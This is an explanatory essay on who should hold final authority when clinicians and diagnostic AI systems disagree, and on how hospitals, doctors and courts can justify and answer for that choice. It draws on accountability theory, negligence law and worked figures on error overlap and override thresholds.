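# Who answers for the choice between human and AI experts, and how that choice can be justified

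## What it means to decide who has the last word

Hospitals, benefits agencies, courts and armies increasingly have a trained professional and an AI system working on the same case. Such a system is often called an expert system, which here means any AI system that does a human expert's task (in older writing the term meant a program that ran on hand-written rules). The professional and the system sometimes recommend different things, and final authority is the power to decide what happens then. Whoever gives that authority to the human or the machine may later have to defend the choice, and people disagree about who that person is and what defence would be good enough.

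A patient comes to an emergency department with a blood clot in the lungs. Treatment helps at first, but then the symptoms get worse. The doctor thinks the clot medication is failing. A diagnostic system, working from the patient's records, ranks lupus as the most likely cause. Lupus is an autoimmune disease that can lead to inflammation of the heart. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) described a case like this from a Boston hospital, in which the system was correct. The researchers ran the system on a past case, so its answer did not affect anyone's treatment. Now suppose the disagreement happens live, with the patient getting worse so quickly that the doctor has no time to work through the system's reasons, and the hospital has a written rule that staff must follow the system in such situations.

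Three parties affect what happens next. The system makes a recommendation. The doctor is the front-line expert, the professional who works with the system on the individual case. The delegator is whoever wrote the rule, perhaps a medical director or a committee. The delegator is not in the room and has probably never met the patient, yet their decision determines the treatment.

Whoever decides who has the last word is easy to overlook. Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, described a dispute in Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*. An elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's AI system flagged sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The protocol required intravenous fluids immediately after a flag. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone and warned that her failing kidneys could not clear the fluid, which might end up in her lungs.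 The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert. He refused, and a doctor who overheard them ordered a drug that raised her blood pressure without adding volume. Everyone present was arguing about an order, but as far as Hart's account goes, none of them had decided that a flag should trigger it.

A rule that favours the doctor is also a choice, and some patients will do worse because of it. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) compared OpenAI's o1 model with two attending physicians on 79 real emergency cases. Two other physicians graded the lists of diagnoses, and mostly could not tell whether a human or a model had written them. At triage, when patients are first sorted on arrival, the model's list included the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 65.8% of cases, compared with 54.4% and 48.1%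 for the physicians. By admission, when more information was available, the model's lead over the better physician had shrunk to about four percentage points.

These percentages are track records, averages of past performance over many cases. A rule for disagreement cases, those in which human and system recommend different actions, needs evidence from those cases alone. At triage the model succeeded in 52 of the 79 cases and the better physician in 43, a lead of nine. That lead could come from nine cases in which only the model succeeded and none in which only the physician did, or from 36 and 27 such cases respectively. Where the choice between them made a difference, a rule to follow the system would never be wrong under the first split but would be wrong more than two-fifths of the time under the second.

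Brodeur and colleagues call the emergency comparison a proof of concept, because emergency decisions are often less about naming the disease than about where to send the patient and what to do immediately. According to Michigan Public, none of the researchers thinks the findings support replacing doctors. Still, a hospital that knows these figures and leaves its doctors in charge is making a choice, and Millar and Kerr argue in *Delegation, relinquishment, and responsibility* that whoever gave the humans authority would then be asked to justify it. Doctors may feel the pressure as well, since research reported in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) suggests that such doctors could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit.

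### Four arrangements

Final authority can be shared between human and AI experts. The usual arrangements differ in how much a human must do before the AI's answer takes effect.

In the lightest arrangement, the AI only advises. Cheng (2026), in *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)*, summarised an evaluation of a support tool for triage nurses. With the tool, nurses more accurately identified the patients who needed critical care, and patients moved through the department faster. If such a tool is purely advisory, the nurse can disregard its output without asking anyone.

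The system's answer can also be the default, which stands unless a human overrides it in a particular case. How much authority this leaves the human depends on how difficult and risky an override is. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* relayed the 2023 account of Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California. An alert flagged one of her patients for sepsis, and she was sure the algorithm had failed to allow for his leukaemia. She said she needed a doctor's approval to override it and could face discipline if she turned out to be wrong. She drew his blood, and the test came back negative. The medical center disputed her description of the arrangement, saying that it recommends such protocols without requiring them and does not discipline nurses for an override unless they blatantly breach standards of care.

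Other nurses may be in her position. National Nurses United, a nurses' union, surveyed 1,042 registered nurses, and 24% said AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were against patients' interests. Of that group, 17% said they could override the algorithm, 31% said they could not, and 34% said they needed permission from a doctor or supervisor. The union has a stake in the matter, and the answers show only what nurses believed the rules were. But a nurse deciding whether to object on a night shift acts on that belief.

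A third possibility is that the system acts and a human checks a sample of its decisions afterwards. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a research leader whose AI agent handles dozens of messages an hour. Approving each message would defeat the purpose of having the agent. Reviewing overall patterns from time to time keeps the speed, but is too coarse to protect everything she cares about. In a hospital, sampling can improve later decisions, but it comes too late to help the patients in the sample.

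Finally, the system may act alone. Scientific American mentions systems that can adjust a patient's oxygen flow or reorder the triage queue with little human input, and a pilot project in Utah in which a chatbot renews prescriptions despite objections from physician associations. Even then, the delegator sets the system's limits beforehand, and what happens to the patient depends more on those limits when the front-line expert does less. Baum and colleagues want people to set the rules deliberately, including when the system must hand a case to a human, then inspect the results and revise the rules.

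### What accountability requires

In ordinary speech, "accountable" is often just a compliment. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, distinguishes this sense, accountability as a virtue, from accountability as a mechanism, which is the sense that matters here. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) defines the mechanism as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and defend its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

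In the emergency department the actor could be the doctor, the delegator or the hospital as a whole, but not the AI system. Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Follow the Norm* that AI systems lack the legal personhood an actor needs. They use a system's written rationales as a stand-in account for auditing, but say that this is a method and not a finding of guilt. Identifying the human actor is also hard. One group may have bought the tool, another set its alert threshold, and a director who has since left may have signed the protocol. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. A forum can hold the organisation itself to account, start with the people at the top, pick any member, or judge each person on their own contribution. Bovens thinks the last is morally the most adequate. Courts often hold the organisation accountable, which spares them from working out who did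 what.

The forum might be a court, an inspectorate, a professional tribunal or a newspaper, and each has its own standards. The choice of forum can also determine who has to appear. Bovens describes medical disciplinary tribunals as asking how far an individual physician's performance met professional standards. Such a tribunal would question the doctor who followed or broke the rule, and might never hear from the committee that wrote it.

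An account, in this sense, has to explain conduct. After Hart's story, a hospital spokesperson declined to discuss the case and described AI as a tool that supports the judgement of care teams. Bovens counts journalists among possible forums, but the spokesperson's statement expressed only a general attitude and did not explain the conduct. A proper account would have explained why a sepsis flag led to an order for fluids and what staff were supposed to do with dialysis patients.

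The forum then judges, and its judgement can be mixed. It might find that the rule was sound but that the hospital trained nobody to use it. Consequences can include damages, disciplinary measures, bad publicity or an order to rewrite the rule. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible. A hospital that publishes its system's error rates is transparent, but it is not accountable if nobody is entitled to question it about them.

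### Cause, blame, answers and compensation

"Who was responsible?" can mean several things, and the answer can be a different person for each meaning. Suppose a nurse in Hart's position obeys the order and the fluid fills the patient's lungs.

The nurse is causally responsible because the nurse started the drip, but that doesn't determine whether the nurse is at fault. Jeroen van den Hoven, a philosopher of technology, has argued that people who work with expert information systems can cause accidents without being morally responsible for them. In *How to be a responsible slave*, Rooksby (2009) raises two objections to this argument.

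Blame needs fault. A supervisor who saw the catheter, understood the danger and pressed on to save time would deserve it.

Someone is answerable when others can fairly demand their reasons, whether or not they are at fault. The patient's family can ask the hospital why a flag triggers fluids, even if the rule turns out to be a good one. Baum and colleagues defend a strict version of this for people who deploy AI agents. They argue that deployers had an earlier opportunity to take precautions, so they must answer even if they can show that they did nothing wrong.

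Liability is a legal duty to compensate or to bear a penalty. A hospital may have to pay for an employee's negligence even if its managers did nothing wrong. In malpractice cases, the usual test is the standard of care, which is the care the law expects of a reasonable professional or institution. Some philosophers think there are also responsibility gaps, which are cases of harm where someone seems to deserve blame but nobody meets the conditions for it.

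Once the right person is before a forum, they can justify the conduct or excuse it. To justify it, they argue that it was right: "We gave the system final authority because it did better than our doctors on patients like ours, and we would do it again." To excuse it, they admit that it was wrong but deny or reduce the blame: "We should have tested it on dialysis patients first, but the winter surge left us nobody to do it." The hospital may keep the rule if it was justified, but by offering an excuse it concedes that the rule has to change, and it cannot use the same excuse next year.

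### Before and after the outcome

The delegator writes the rule before the patient arrives, so a fair judge asks what the delegator knew then and what a reasonable inquiry would have found. The outcome alone cannot show whether the choice was justified, because every available rule will fail some patients. In the triage comparison, the model missed the diagnosis in 27 of the 79 cases and the better physician missed it in 36. If a bad result were enough to condemn a choice, deferring to the model and deferring to the physician would both be condemned, and the next delegator would not learn which rule to adopt. Millar and Kerr observe that a disagreement in which the system is right looks the same as one in which it is wrong until the result is in.

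This standard is stricter than it may sound, because an organisation can know things that its decision-makers do not. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) describes how caveats weaken or vanish as an analysis passes from one competent person to the next, until an executive with the authority to commit the organisation approves a summary without them. If a test report contains a warning about dialysis patients but the board sees only a slide with an average on it, the board members can truthfully say that they did not know. It is much harder for the hospital to say so. Knowledge also changes over time, so a rule that was easy to defend before anyone had run a comparison like the one in Boston now needs a new defence.

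*An Interactionist View of Accountability* says that accountability "basically takes place ex post", so forums usually examine the choice after the event. Courts see the cases that went badly, because patients whom a rule saved do not usually find out and have nothing to complain of. This skews the evidence. If a patient is harmed in a case where the advisers disagreed, and the other recommendation would have prevented the harm, the file will show that staff followed the wrong adviser, whichever one the rule favoured. People who know the outcome also tend to judge the decision by it, a habit psychologists call outcome bias.

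A forum can ask for reasons before any harm occurs. Bovens notes that parliamentary committees sometimes make ministers explain their positions before the ministers leave for a European council, and may make them change course. A health inspectorate could likewise ask a hospital for its reasons before a rule on final authority takes effect. Reasons the hospital recorded then would carry more weight in court than reasons its lawyers put together after a death.

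People who have written about this choice disagree on two questions. The first is whether it is enough that the chosen adviser is right more often, or whether the person delegating the decision also needs reasons that apply to the particular patient. The second is who owes the justification: the doctor who acted, the hospital that made the rule or the company that built the system.

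## The view that a better track record justifies giving the machine authority

Millar and Kerr, a philosopher and a law professor, think that being right more often than human experts is enough to justify giving a machine authority. They presented their argument in 2012 at the first We Robot conference in Miami and later published it in the collection *Robot Law*. They argue that once a machine is good enough to count as an expert, anyone who keeps humans in charge will have trouble defending that choice. They do not say that any machine of the time deserved final authority.

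Millar and Kerr's model was Watson, the IBM computer that beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 and was then adapted by IBM for medicine. Watson's programmers could not predict its answers even though they could read its code, because the answers depended on a vast and changing body of text. Human experts cannot write down all the rules they follow either, and Millar and Kerr think this likeness is close enough to call such machines "expert robots" instead of tools.

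Millar and Kerr define a robot as an expert when strong evidence shows that it can consistently do a well-defined set of tasks traditionally done by human experts, with better results on average than the average human expert. Reading scans better than radiologists does not make a system an expert at choosing treatments, and a promising system that nobody has tested is not yet an expert. Because the comparison is with the average expert, the same software could outperform the staff of one hospital and fall short of the specialists at another. A robot can meet this definition without explaining itself. Millar and Kerr treat explanation as one of many ways to display expertise, and think the success rate matters most.

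Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019), in *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, report that a University of Texas cancer center cancelled its flagship Watson project, and that engineers found unsafe treatment recommendations in a version that IBM had trained on hypothetical patients. Watson for Oncology, the cancer product, reproduced the treatment preferences of doctors at one New York hospital and had not learned from what happened to patients. These failures don't refute the argument that a machine should have authority if its track record is better, but a hospital that gave Watson authority because it was famous would have had no track record to cite.

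The argument that a machine ought to decide because it does better on average relies on evidence-based practice, the idea that professionals should act on the best available evidence about what works. If that evidence suggests that one option is the most likely to turn out well, they ought to take it. Millar and Kerr call this the normative pull of evidence. A pharmacist ought to recommend acetaminophen for a high fever over a less effective drug, and they think that choosing between two advisers is no different from choosing between two drugs.

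Millar and Kerr quote the standard account of evidence-based medicine, which tells clinicians to combine research evidence with their own expertise. A doctor could depart from the system's advice and still claim to be following that account. To close this gap in the argument, Millar and Kerr concentrate on cases where the two advisers differ only in their track records.

### What the delegator can say afterwards

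When the human and the system disagree, people should compare their reasons if there is time. If the system has plainly malfunctioned, as when Watson suggested that Toronto was a U.S. city, a human should overrule it. The hard cases are those in which both recommendations are plausible and there is no time to examine the reasons for them.

Such a case has four possible outcomes. If both advisers recommend something that turns out well, nobody asks who was in charge. If both recommend something harmful, it makes no difference which had final authority, and the human looks at least as blameworthy as the machine. In the other two outcomes, only one adviser is right, and the delegator's rule determines what happens to the patient.

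If the system is right and the doctor is wrong, a delegator who gave the doctor authority has a harmed patient, whose family will ask why the hospital preferred the adviser it knew to be weaker. Millar and Kerr expect such demands to be "difficult to meet". Had the delegator given the system authority, the patient would be healthy, and the delegator could point to the system's record if the patient objected to being left to a machine.

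Now suppose the system is wrong and the doctor is right. The delegator who trusted the system has the same defence as before, even though the patient was harmed, because the system was still the better bet when the hospital wrote the rule. The delegator who trusted the doctor probably has no complaint to answer, but if asked for a justification, could offer only the good result. The argument centres on this asymmetry: the evidence supports trusting the system whether or not the patient does well.

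Millar and Kerr cite a suggestion by the machine ethics writers Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen that the public might forgive a human's mistake more readily than a robot's. Millar and Kerr accept that this could happen but deny that it would justify putting the weaker adviser in charge. They also reject a compromise in which doctors may overrule the system when the evidence against it is "clear". A doctor who disagrees with the system will tend to find the evidence against it clear, so that confidence does not show who is right.

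A doctor who overrules the system may save the patient. Millar and Kerr call this moral luck, a term from the philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel for cases in which our judgement of people depends on things they could not control. For example, if two drivers run the same red light and only one hits a pedestrian, we blame that driver more, though both drove equally badly. Likewise, a doctor who had no way to tell which adviser was right cannot justify overruling the system by the good outcome.

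Millar and Kerr go too far in saying that such overrides are "always" moral luck. That is true of a doctor who cannot tell good overrides from bad ones. But a doctor who has overruled the system several hundred times and been right in three-quarters of those cases isn't just lucky. She has a track record for overrides, and by Millar and Kerr's own principle the delegator ought to use it as evidence. Their argument is therefore much stronger against giving humans the last word in every disagreement than against letting them overrule the system occasionally.

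They also admit to a paradox. Suppose the hospital follows the system, the patient dies and the family sues. If a doctor had made the diagnosis, expert witnesses could explain how the doctor reached it and argue about whether the reasoning was sound. If the system made it, perhaps nobody can reconstruct the reasoning, including the people who built the system. The hospital can then only cite past success rates. It chose the system based on evidence, but has no evidence about why the system gave this answer. Product liability law does not fit well either, because a system with a 10% error rate will make errors even when it is working as designed.

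One of the two authors admits to deep sympathy for fictional doctors like Gregory House, who would ignore the machine and follow their intuition. They concede that this is not much help in court if the machine is right nine times in ten and the human seven.

### One thousand cases

Millar and Kerr mention those figures in passing. To work them through, take 1,000 yes-or-no cases, such as whether a patient has an infection. The figures have to describe all the cases, not only the disagreements. This is because when two advisers disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one is right, so their success rates in disagreements must add up to 100%. Assume also that the system's errors and the human's are independent, so that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely.

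Both are then right in 630 cases (0.9 × 0.7 × 1,000). Only the system is right in 270, only the human is right in 70, and both are wrong in 30. They disagree in 340 cases, and the system is right in 270 of these, or 79%. Always following the system gives 900 correct answers, while always following the human gives 700. A hospital that always sides with its doctors spares 70 patients the system's errors but exposes 270 to the doctors' errors.

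Letting the human override the system selectively is a different policy. Each good override adds a correct answer to the system's 900 and each bad one removes one, so if all errors do equal harm, overriding helps only when the human is right in more than half of the overrides. A doctor who overrode the system in 70 disagreements picked at random would be right in about 14 and wrong in about 56, and the total would fall to about 858. But a doctor who made 50 good overrides and 20 bad ones would bring the total to 930, which is better than either adviser alone.

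That doctor is no better at diagnosis than before and would still get only 700 cases right alone. But she has a sense of when to trust her own judgement over the system's, perhaps because she can see something that the system cannot, as Adam Hart saw the dialysis catheter. She has to catch 50 of the 70 errors that she could correct, while objecting in only 20 of the 270 cases in which the system is right and she is wrong. Finding out whether real professionals can do this would take evidence beyond the two success rates.

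Human and machine errors are probably not independent in practice. A blurred scan is hard for everyone, and a system that learns from doctors' labels may learn their mistakes. But Froomkin and colleagues point out that neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples, sometimes make confident mistakes that no human would make. In the table, the success rates stay at 90% and 70%, and only the overlap between errors changes.

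| How the errors overlap | Both right | Only system right | Only human right | Both wrong | System's share of disagreements | Most correct answers possible with overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The human errs wherever the system does | 700 | 200 | 0 | 100 | 100% | 900 |
| Independent errors | 630 | 270 | 70 | 30 | 79% | 970 |
| No shared errors | 600 | 300 | 100 | 0 | 75% | 1,000 |

The system is right in at least three-quarters of the disagreements in every row, so always siding with the human is not sensible, whatever the overlap. But the overlap determines what overrides could achieve. In the first row every override is a mistake, while in the last a doctor who always knew when to override the system could get every case right.

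Unequal harms change the result more. Let *p* be the chance that the human is right in a given override, *G* the harm that a good override prevents, and *B* the harm that a bad one causes. Overriding is worthwhile when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*, or when *p* exceeds *B*/(*B* + *G*). If the two harms are equal, the threshold is one-half, as before.

Suppose that missing an infection is nine times as bad as giving antibiotics to someone who doesn't need them. If the system finds no infection and the doctor wants to treat, the doctor's view should prevail when it has more than a one-tenth chance of being right. If the system recommends treatment and the doctor wants to hold off, the threshold is nine-tenths. If half the patients are infected and each adviser is equally accurate on infected and healthy patients, the doctor will want to treat against the system's advice in 170 of the 1,000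 cases and will be right in 35 of them, or 21%. That is a poor record, but it is well above one-tenth. Treating all 170 patients catches 35 infections and gives 135 people antibiotics they don't need, which on these weights leaves the patients better off as a group.

So the best simple rule here is to treat whenever either adviser recommends it. This rule gets only 800 cases right, 100 fewer than the system alone, but it does less harm. Millar and Kerr define expertise by good results, not accuracy, so the example doesn't refute their argument. But the track records that hospitals see are usually percentages of correct answers, and a delegator who relied on them here would choose the wrong rule.

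### Accuracy before explanation

The paradox about the lawsuit depends on the expectation that experts can explain themselves. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has often failed to meet that expectation. Structural engineers can explain why a bridge will bear a load because they know nearly all the relevant causes. Doctors usually know far less. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although how it works remains uncertain. A clinician's judgement about an unusual patient may also draw on associations that colleagues cannot inspect.

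Plausible explanations have also hurt people. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would keep cancer from coming back. A series of clinical trials showed that this theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A that were supposed to protect them. The researchers stopped the trial early because these participants were getting more cancer, and dying more often, than the comparison group. London concludes that where little is known about causes, careful testing should count for more than a good explanation. He calls a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models "a lethal prejudice" unless patients gain something else in return.

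On this view, the hospital in the lawsuit is in roughly the position of a psychiatrist who cannot say why lithium failed a particular patient. The comparison is fair only up to a point, because the evidence for a diagnostic system goes out of date faster than the evidence for lithium. Lithium is the same substance in every hospital, but Froomkin and colleagues note that a diagnostic system may do worse when the scanner changes or the data come from a hospital with slightly different procedures.

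London's own conditions are strict, and his reading of a well-known example shows why. A neural network predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than rival models, but it rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. Hospitals had been sending asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which was keeping them alive. London thinks the case shows the danger of using a model for the wrong task, though many people take it as proof that humans must be able to see inside a model. The low rating was correct for asthmatic patients who were going to receive the usual intensive care, but using it as a reason to send them home would be disastrous.

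He therefore wants regulators to restrict each system to the specific decisions for which developers have shown it to be accurate. Testing should use data from varied settings, followed by trials against existing care and then regular checks. A track record would then justify authority only over the kind of decision tested, so excellent predictions of who will die would not by themselves justify letting a system decide who gets a bed.

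London sometimes writes as though a hospital had to choose between accuracy and explanation. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* disputes this, arguing that even approximate explanations can make a clinician and a system more accurate together. In the 1,000 cases, an explanation would be worth giving if it helped the doctor find more of the 70 errors without leading the doctor to override many more correct answers.

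Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, agree with London that people can trust a system whose workings they cannot follow. They also argue against relying on explanations, because an explanation often comes from a second program that describes what the first one is doing. Users then need a reason to trust the second program, which may be just as hard to inspect. Their alternative, computational reliabilism, holds that people are justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. On this view, an oncologist may believe the chemotherapy dose that a reliable system calculates without being able to retrace the calculation.

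Durán and Jongsma think reliability requires more than a good track record. Developers should check the system against known answers and experimental data, and test whether its results reflect something real or come from a simplification in the model. The history of successful and unsuccessful uses and the judgement of experts in the field also count. Durán and Jongsma add that reliability varies from place to place, and say that Watson for Oncology was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen.

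Durán and Jongsma disagree with Millar and Kerr about what a system's reliability justifies. Suppose a reliable system warns that a premature baby is at raised risk of sepsis. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once. Others would wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill. Both groups believe the warning, and both think they are putting safety first. Durán and Jongsma conclude that reliability justifies believing a result but is not enough to justify acting on it, and they want humans to stay involved in the decision.

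Under the break-even rule, the two groups of doctors can agree about *p*, the probability, and still disagree about *G* and *B*, the harms, and they can't learn how to weigh those harms from a track record. Millar and Kerr could reply that the delegator can weigh them beforehand and write the result into the rule. That may be the best anyone can do in an emergency, but it is harder to defend when there is time to ask the parents, because the delegator has already decided for them.

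### When courts require the better machine

Froomkin and colleagues argue that American negligence law may take the choice away from the delegator. In 1932 the appeals court judge Learned Hand held that it was negligent to send a tugboat to sea without a working radio to receive storm warnings, although tugs did not generally carry one. He reasoned that a whole trade can be too slow to adopt a useful device. Courts were long more lenient with doctors, judging them by what other doctors customarily did, but that protection has been weakening. In 1974 the Supreme Court of Washington State held that a patient under 40 should have had a cheap test for glaucoma, even though eye doctors did not routinely test people that young.

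Diagnostic AI could go the same way quickly, because a hospital can send its data to a remote service instead of installing expensive equipment. Once courts treat the better system as the standard of care, a doctor who follows it is fairly safe from liability, and one who overrides it takes "a terrible malpractice risk". Doctors would still have to reject an absurd diagnosis, but in other cases the law would add the threat of damages to the asymmetry that Millar and Kerr described.

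To keep the argument simple, Froomkin and colleagues assume a system that makes fewer errors of one kind and no more of the other, which avoids weighing missed infections against needless antibiotics. Real systems may not meet that condition. A change in the standard of care was also still a forecast in May 2026, when the law professor Sara Gerke said in Physicians Practice (2026) that AI could eventually redefine it. In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, Berz would recognise a duty to rely on AI only where the institution has endorsed the system and doctors have meaningful transparency.

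Courts can also settle on a technology too early. Initial studies suggested that electronic fetal monitoring, which tracks a baby's heartbeat during labour, would halve deaths during birth and cases of cerebral palsy. Later studies undermined those predictions, but Froomkin and colleagues report that malpractice verdicts continued.

They do not welcome the future they predict, although one of them co-wrote the 2012 argument. The worry goes back to the Miami conference, where Michael Froomkin asked whether the machine would lead to a loss of medical skill, as Blackman (2012) recorded in *Dr. Watson?*. Blackman's notes also mention the danger of a "robot monoculture", in which everyone depends on one system and repeats its errors.

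The 2019 article explains how this could happen. If hospitals stop needing radiologists to read scans, fewer students will learn to do it. But developers train diagnostic systems on images that human experts have labelled. When hospitals get a sharper scanner, a radiologist can probably read the new images with little difficulty, while the system needs a large new set of labelled examples. By then, there may be few people left who can label them. An old system can sometimes label images for a new one if patients have both kinds of image taken. This is easy with photographs of skin, but with CT scans it would expose a great many patients to extra radiation.

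The system's treatment choices also determine the data that later versions learn from. If it always recommends drugs for a certain cancer, nobody learns whether radiation would have worked better. Missed tumours may not be discovered for years. Froomkin and colleagues fear that improvement could stall and that nobody would be in a good position to notice, though they do not claim that accuracy must decline.

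They would therefore set the standard of care as the system plus meaningful review by a physician. They also consider making doctors liable for an override only if it was grossly negligent, but they expect that doctors would then override the system too often. Under the rule they prefer, a doctor who overrides the system must still show that the decision was reasonable, and the patient cannot win just by showing that the doctor departed from the system's advice. They admit that this will be expensive, that it may price some patients out of care, and that a physician with too many cases to review will catch little beyond obvious errors.

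The harm to patients deserves more attention than they give it. They say that if a doctor and a system together do better than the system alone, ordinary negligence law should require the pair anyway. Their special rule therefore makes a difference only once the doctor no longer improves results for the patient at hand. From then on it protects future patients, and a patient harmed by a bad override could fairly ask why they had to bear that harm to keep radiologists in practice.

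Doctors don't need the last word to preserve much of what Froomkin and colleagues value. Radiologists could read a sample of scans before seeing the system's answer, which would maintain their skill and produce new labels, while the system's answer would still be the one used. Froomkin and colleagues consider a similar idea, a publicly funded corps of specialists who would monitor the systems and create training data, and find it attractive but hard to size and staff. Treatment is a harder problem, since nobody can learn how well radiation works unless some patients receive it. But a trial comparing two accepted treatments, with the patients' consent, would answer that question better than scattered overrides, because the patients for whom doctors overrule a system are likely to differ from other patients.

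## The view that a track record is not enough without reasons

Millar and Kerr ask which of two advisers should have final authority, given the evidence about both. Berz, a legal scholar at Oxford, starts with a doctor who has to defend a decision in court. Suppose the doctor rejected the advice of a system that outperforms the average physician, the advice was right, and the patient was harmed. Berz argues that the system's better record doesn't by itself make the doctor negligent. Doctors have to give reasons for how they treated a particular patient, and she thinks it is unfair to require them to follow a system that leaves them unable to do so.

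### How English courts judge a doctor's decision

English courts hold doctors liable for unreasonable choices, not for every choice that turns out badly. In *Bolam* (1957), a patient suffered severe injuries during electroconvulsive therapy, which the hospital had given without relaxant drugs or physical restraint. Practice varied at the time, and the court found no negligence. Under *Bolam*, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice as proper, even if other doctors would have acted differently.

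In *Bolitho* (1997), a child died after a doctor failed to insert a breathing tube. The House of Lords again found no negligence, but it made clear that the medical opinion supporting a practice must have a logical basis. Experts who defend a practice must have weighed its risks and benefits, and a judge may reject their view if it is illogical. This stops a profession from protecting an outdated habit merely by agreeing on it.

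In an English court, doctors who ignore a better machine may therefore one day have no logical defence. Froomkin and colleagues expect the same in American courts once a system is demonstrably superior. Berz thinks several other conditions must be met first.

### Why an average may not settle the case

AI systems are usually compared with the average doctor, but the doctor in court may not be average. Berz would require evidence that the system's superiority was decisive for this doctor and this patient, and she expects claimants could rarely provide it. A delegator such as a hospital has an easier task, because it can measure its own doctors' performance and write different rules for different departments.

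The patient may not be average either. Many systems learn from old health records without modeling the underlying physiology, so they can do badly when a patient's vital signs are unusual. Berz cites research in which widely used hospital models missed up to two-thirds of critical injuries.

Her next objection comes from the law of evidence, where scholars have long argued that bare statistics are weak grounds for judging an individual. In an example by the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, 1,000 people watch a rodeo but only 499 of them have paid. If the organisers sue one spectator at random, there is a 50.1% chance that he did not pay, which seems to meet the civil standard of "more likely than not". Yet it would be unfair to find against him, because the same figure would count equally against each of the 499 who paid. English judges have also been reluctant to rely on statistics alone.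 In a case about mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos, Lord Phillips said that figures relating exposure to disease were not a satisfactory basis for findings about causation while science could not explain how the disease arises.

However, the rodeo example is about blaming someone for a past act, whereas a delegator has to choose before anyone knows the outcome. The organisers could properly use the same figure to decide whether to build a higher fence. The objection therefore applies more to blaming the doctor than to the delegator's choice. A court shouldn't infer from a system's 90% success rate that a particular override was careless, but a hospital can still use that rate when it writes its rule.

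Berz also worries that a system could do better overall while doing worse for people with rare conditions, or for minorities who seldom appear in its training data. This objection does apply directly to the delegator, because the rule itself causes the harm.

### When a doctor must use or follow a system

Berz proposes a two-stage framework. Before a hospital adopts a system, its doctors should be able to find out what the system is for, where its data came from and where it performs badly. She calls this pre-deployment transparency. Once the system is in use, doctors also need post-deployment interpretability, meaning they can understand in clinical terms why it made a particular recommendation. A malignancy risk of 0.72 would not be enough on its own. The screen could also show which features of the lesion raised the estimate, how uncertain the estimate is, and whether the patient is unlike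 those in the training data.

Doctors need this help partly because they can misread a correct figure. Suppose 1% of the women in a screening programme have breast cancer, and a test detects 90% of cancers but wrongly flags 9% of healthy women. Among 10,000 women, 90 with cancer and 891 without it would test positive, so a woman who tests positive has about a 9% chance of having cancer. A doctor who forgets how rare the disease is may tell her the chance is 90%.

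Berz holds that doctors have a duty to *use* a system only if it has regulatory approval, is transparent, and is endorsed by a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues guidance for the health service in England. Approval makes it lawful to use a system, while a NICE recommendation is evidence that it works well enough to be part of responsible practice. Once these conditions are met, a doctor who doesn't use the system has to explain why. Good reasons include the system being unavailable, the case being outside what it was designed for, or the patient refusing after being properly informed. A doctor who distrusts the system needs evidence, such as a known bias in its training data, rather than just a feeling of unease.

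A doctor has a duty to *follow* a particular recommendation only if the system also suits the patient and the doctor can interpret its answer. A doctor who then departs from the recommendation must point to something about the patient or a recognised limitation of the system. Following a recommendation can also be negligent. Berz imagines a doctor who stops investigating because a system has failed to flag a brain tumour. A NICE recommendation would give this doctor a good initial defence, but that defence would weaken if the patient's history or test results suggested a tumour.

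These conditions are demanding for humans as well as machines. Adam Hart, the nurse who refused to give fluids, could have met them by pointing to the catheter. A doctor who can say only that something felt wrong could not meet them, even if her overrides are usually right and, by Millar and Kerr's principle, her record ought to count. The interpretability condition may also leave patients worse off. If a system is far more accurate than its users but nobody can interpret its answers, doctors never become obliged to follow it, and a patient harmed by a bad override may have no claim.

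### What happens when the records are missing

A duty to give reasons does little for a patient if nobody wrote the reasons down. The patient normally has to prove negligence, but the hospital holds any evidence of what the system recommended. Berz thinks English courts can deal with this without reversing the burden of proof. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet*, the court viewed the claimant's evidence more favourably and the employer's arguments sceptically because the employer had failed to carry out compulsory noise assessments.

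This has limits. In *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan*, the judge refused to draw a conclusion against a defendant over a missing call log, because there had been no duty to keep it. A hospital is therefore most at risk of such a conclusion if it had a duty to keep the system's outputs and failed to. The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. Lawsuits often begin later than that, so a hospital that keeps logs only for the minimum period could still have nothing to show a court. Berz writes that the party that uses a black box "may not be permitted to hide inside it". She also wants doctors to record how they weighed the system's advice, since a log of outputs cannot show why someone accepted or rejected one.

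### Acting on an answer that nobody can check

Berz's doctor could at least consider whether to agree with the system. In *Moral Responsibilities for Systems Development*, Jeroen van den Hoven used the term "epistemic enslavement" for the condition of people whose dependence on computers prevents them from thinking for themselves about what is right and accounting to others for what they did.

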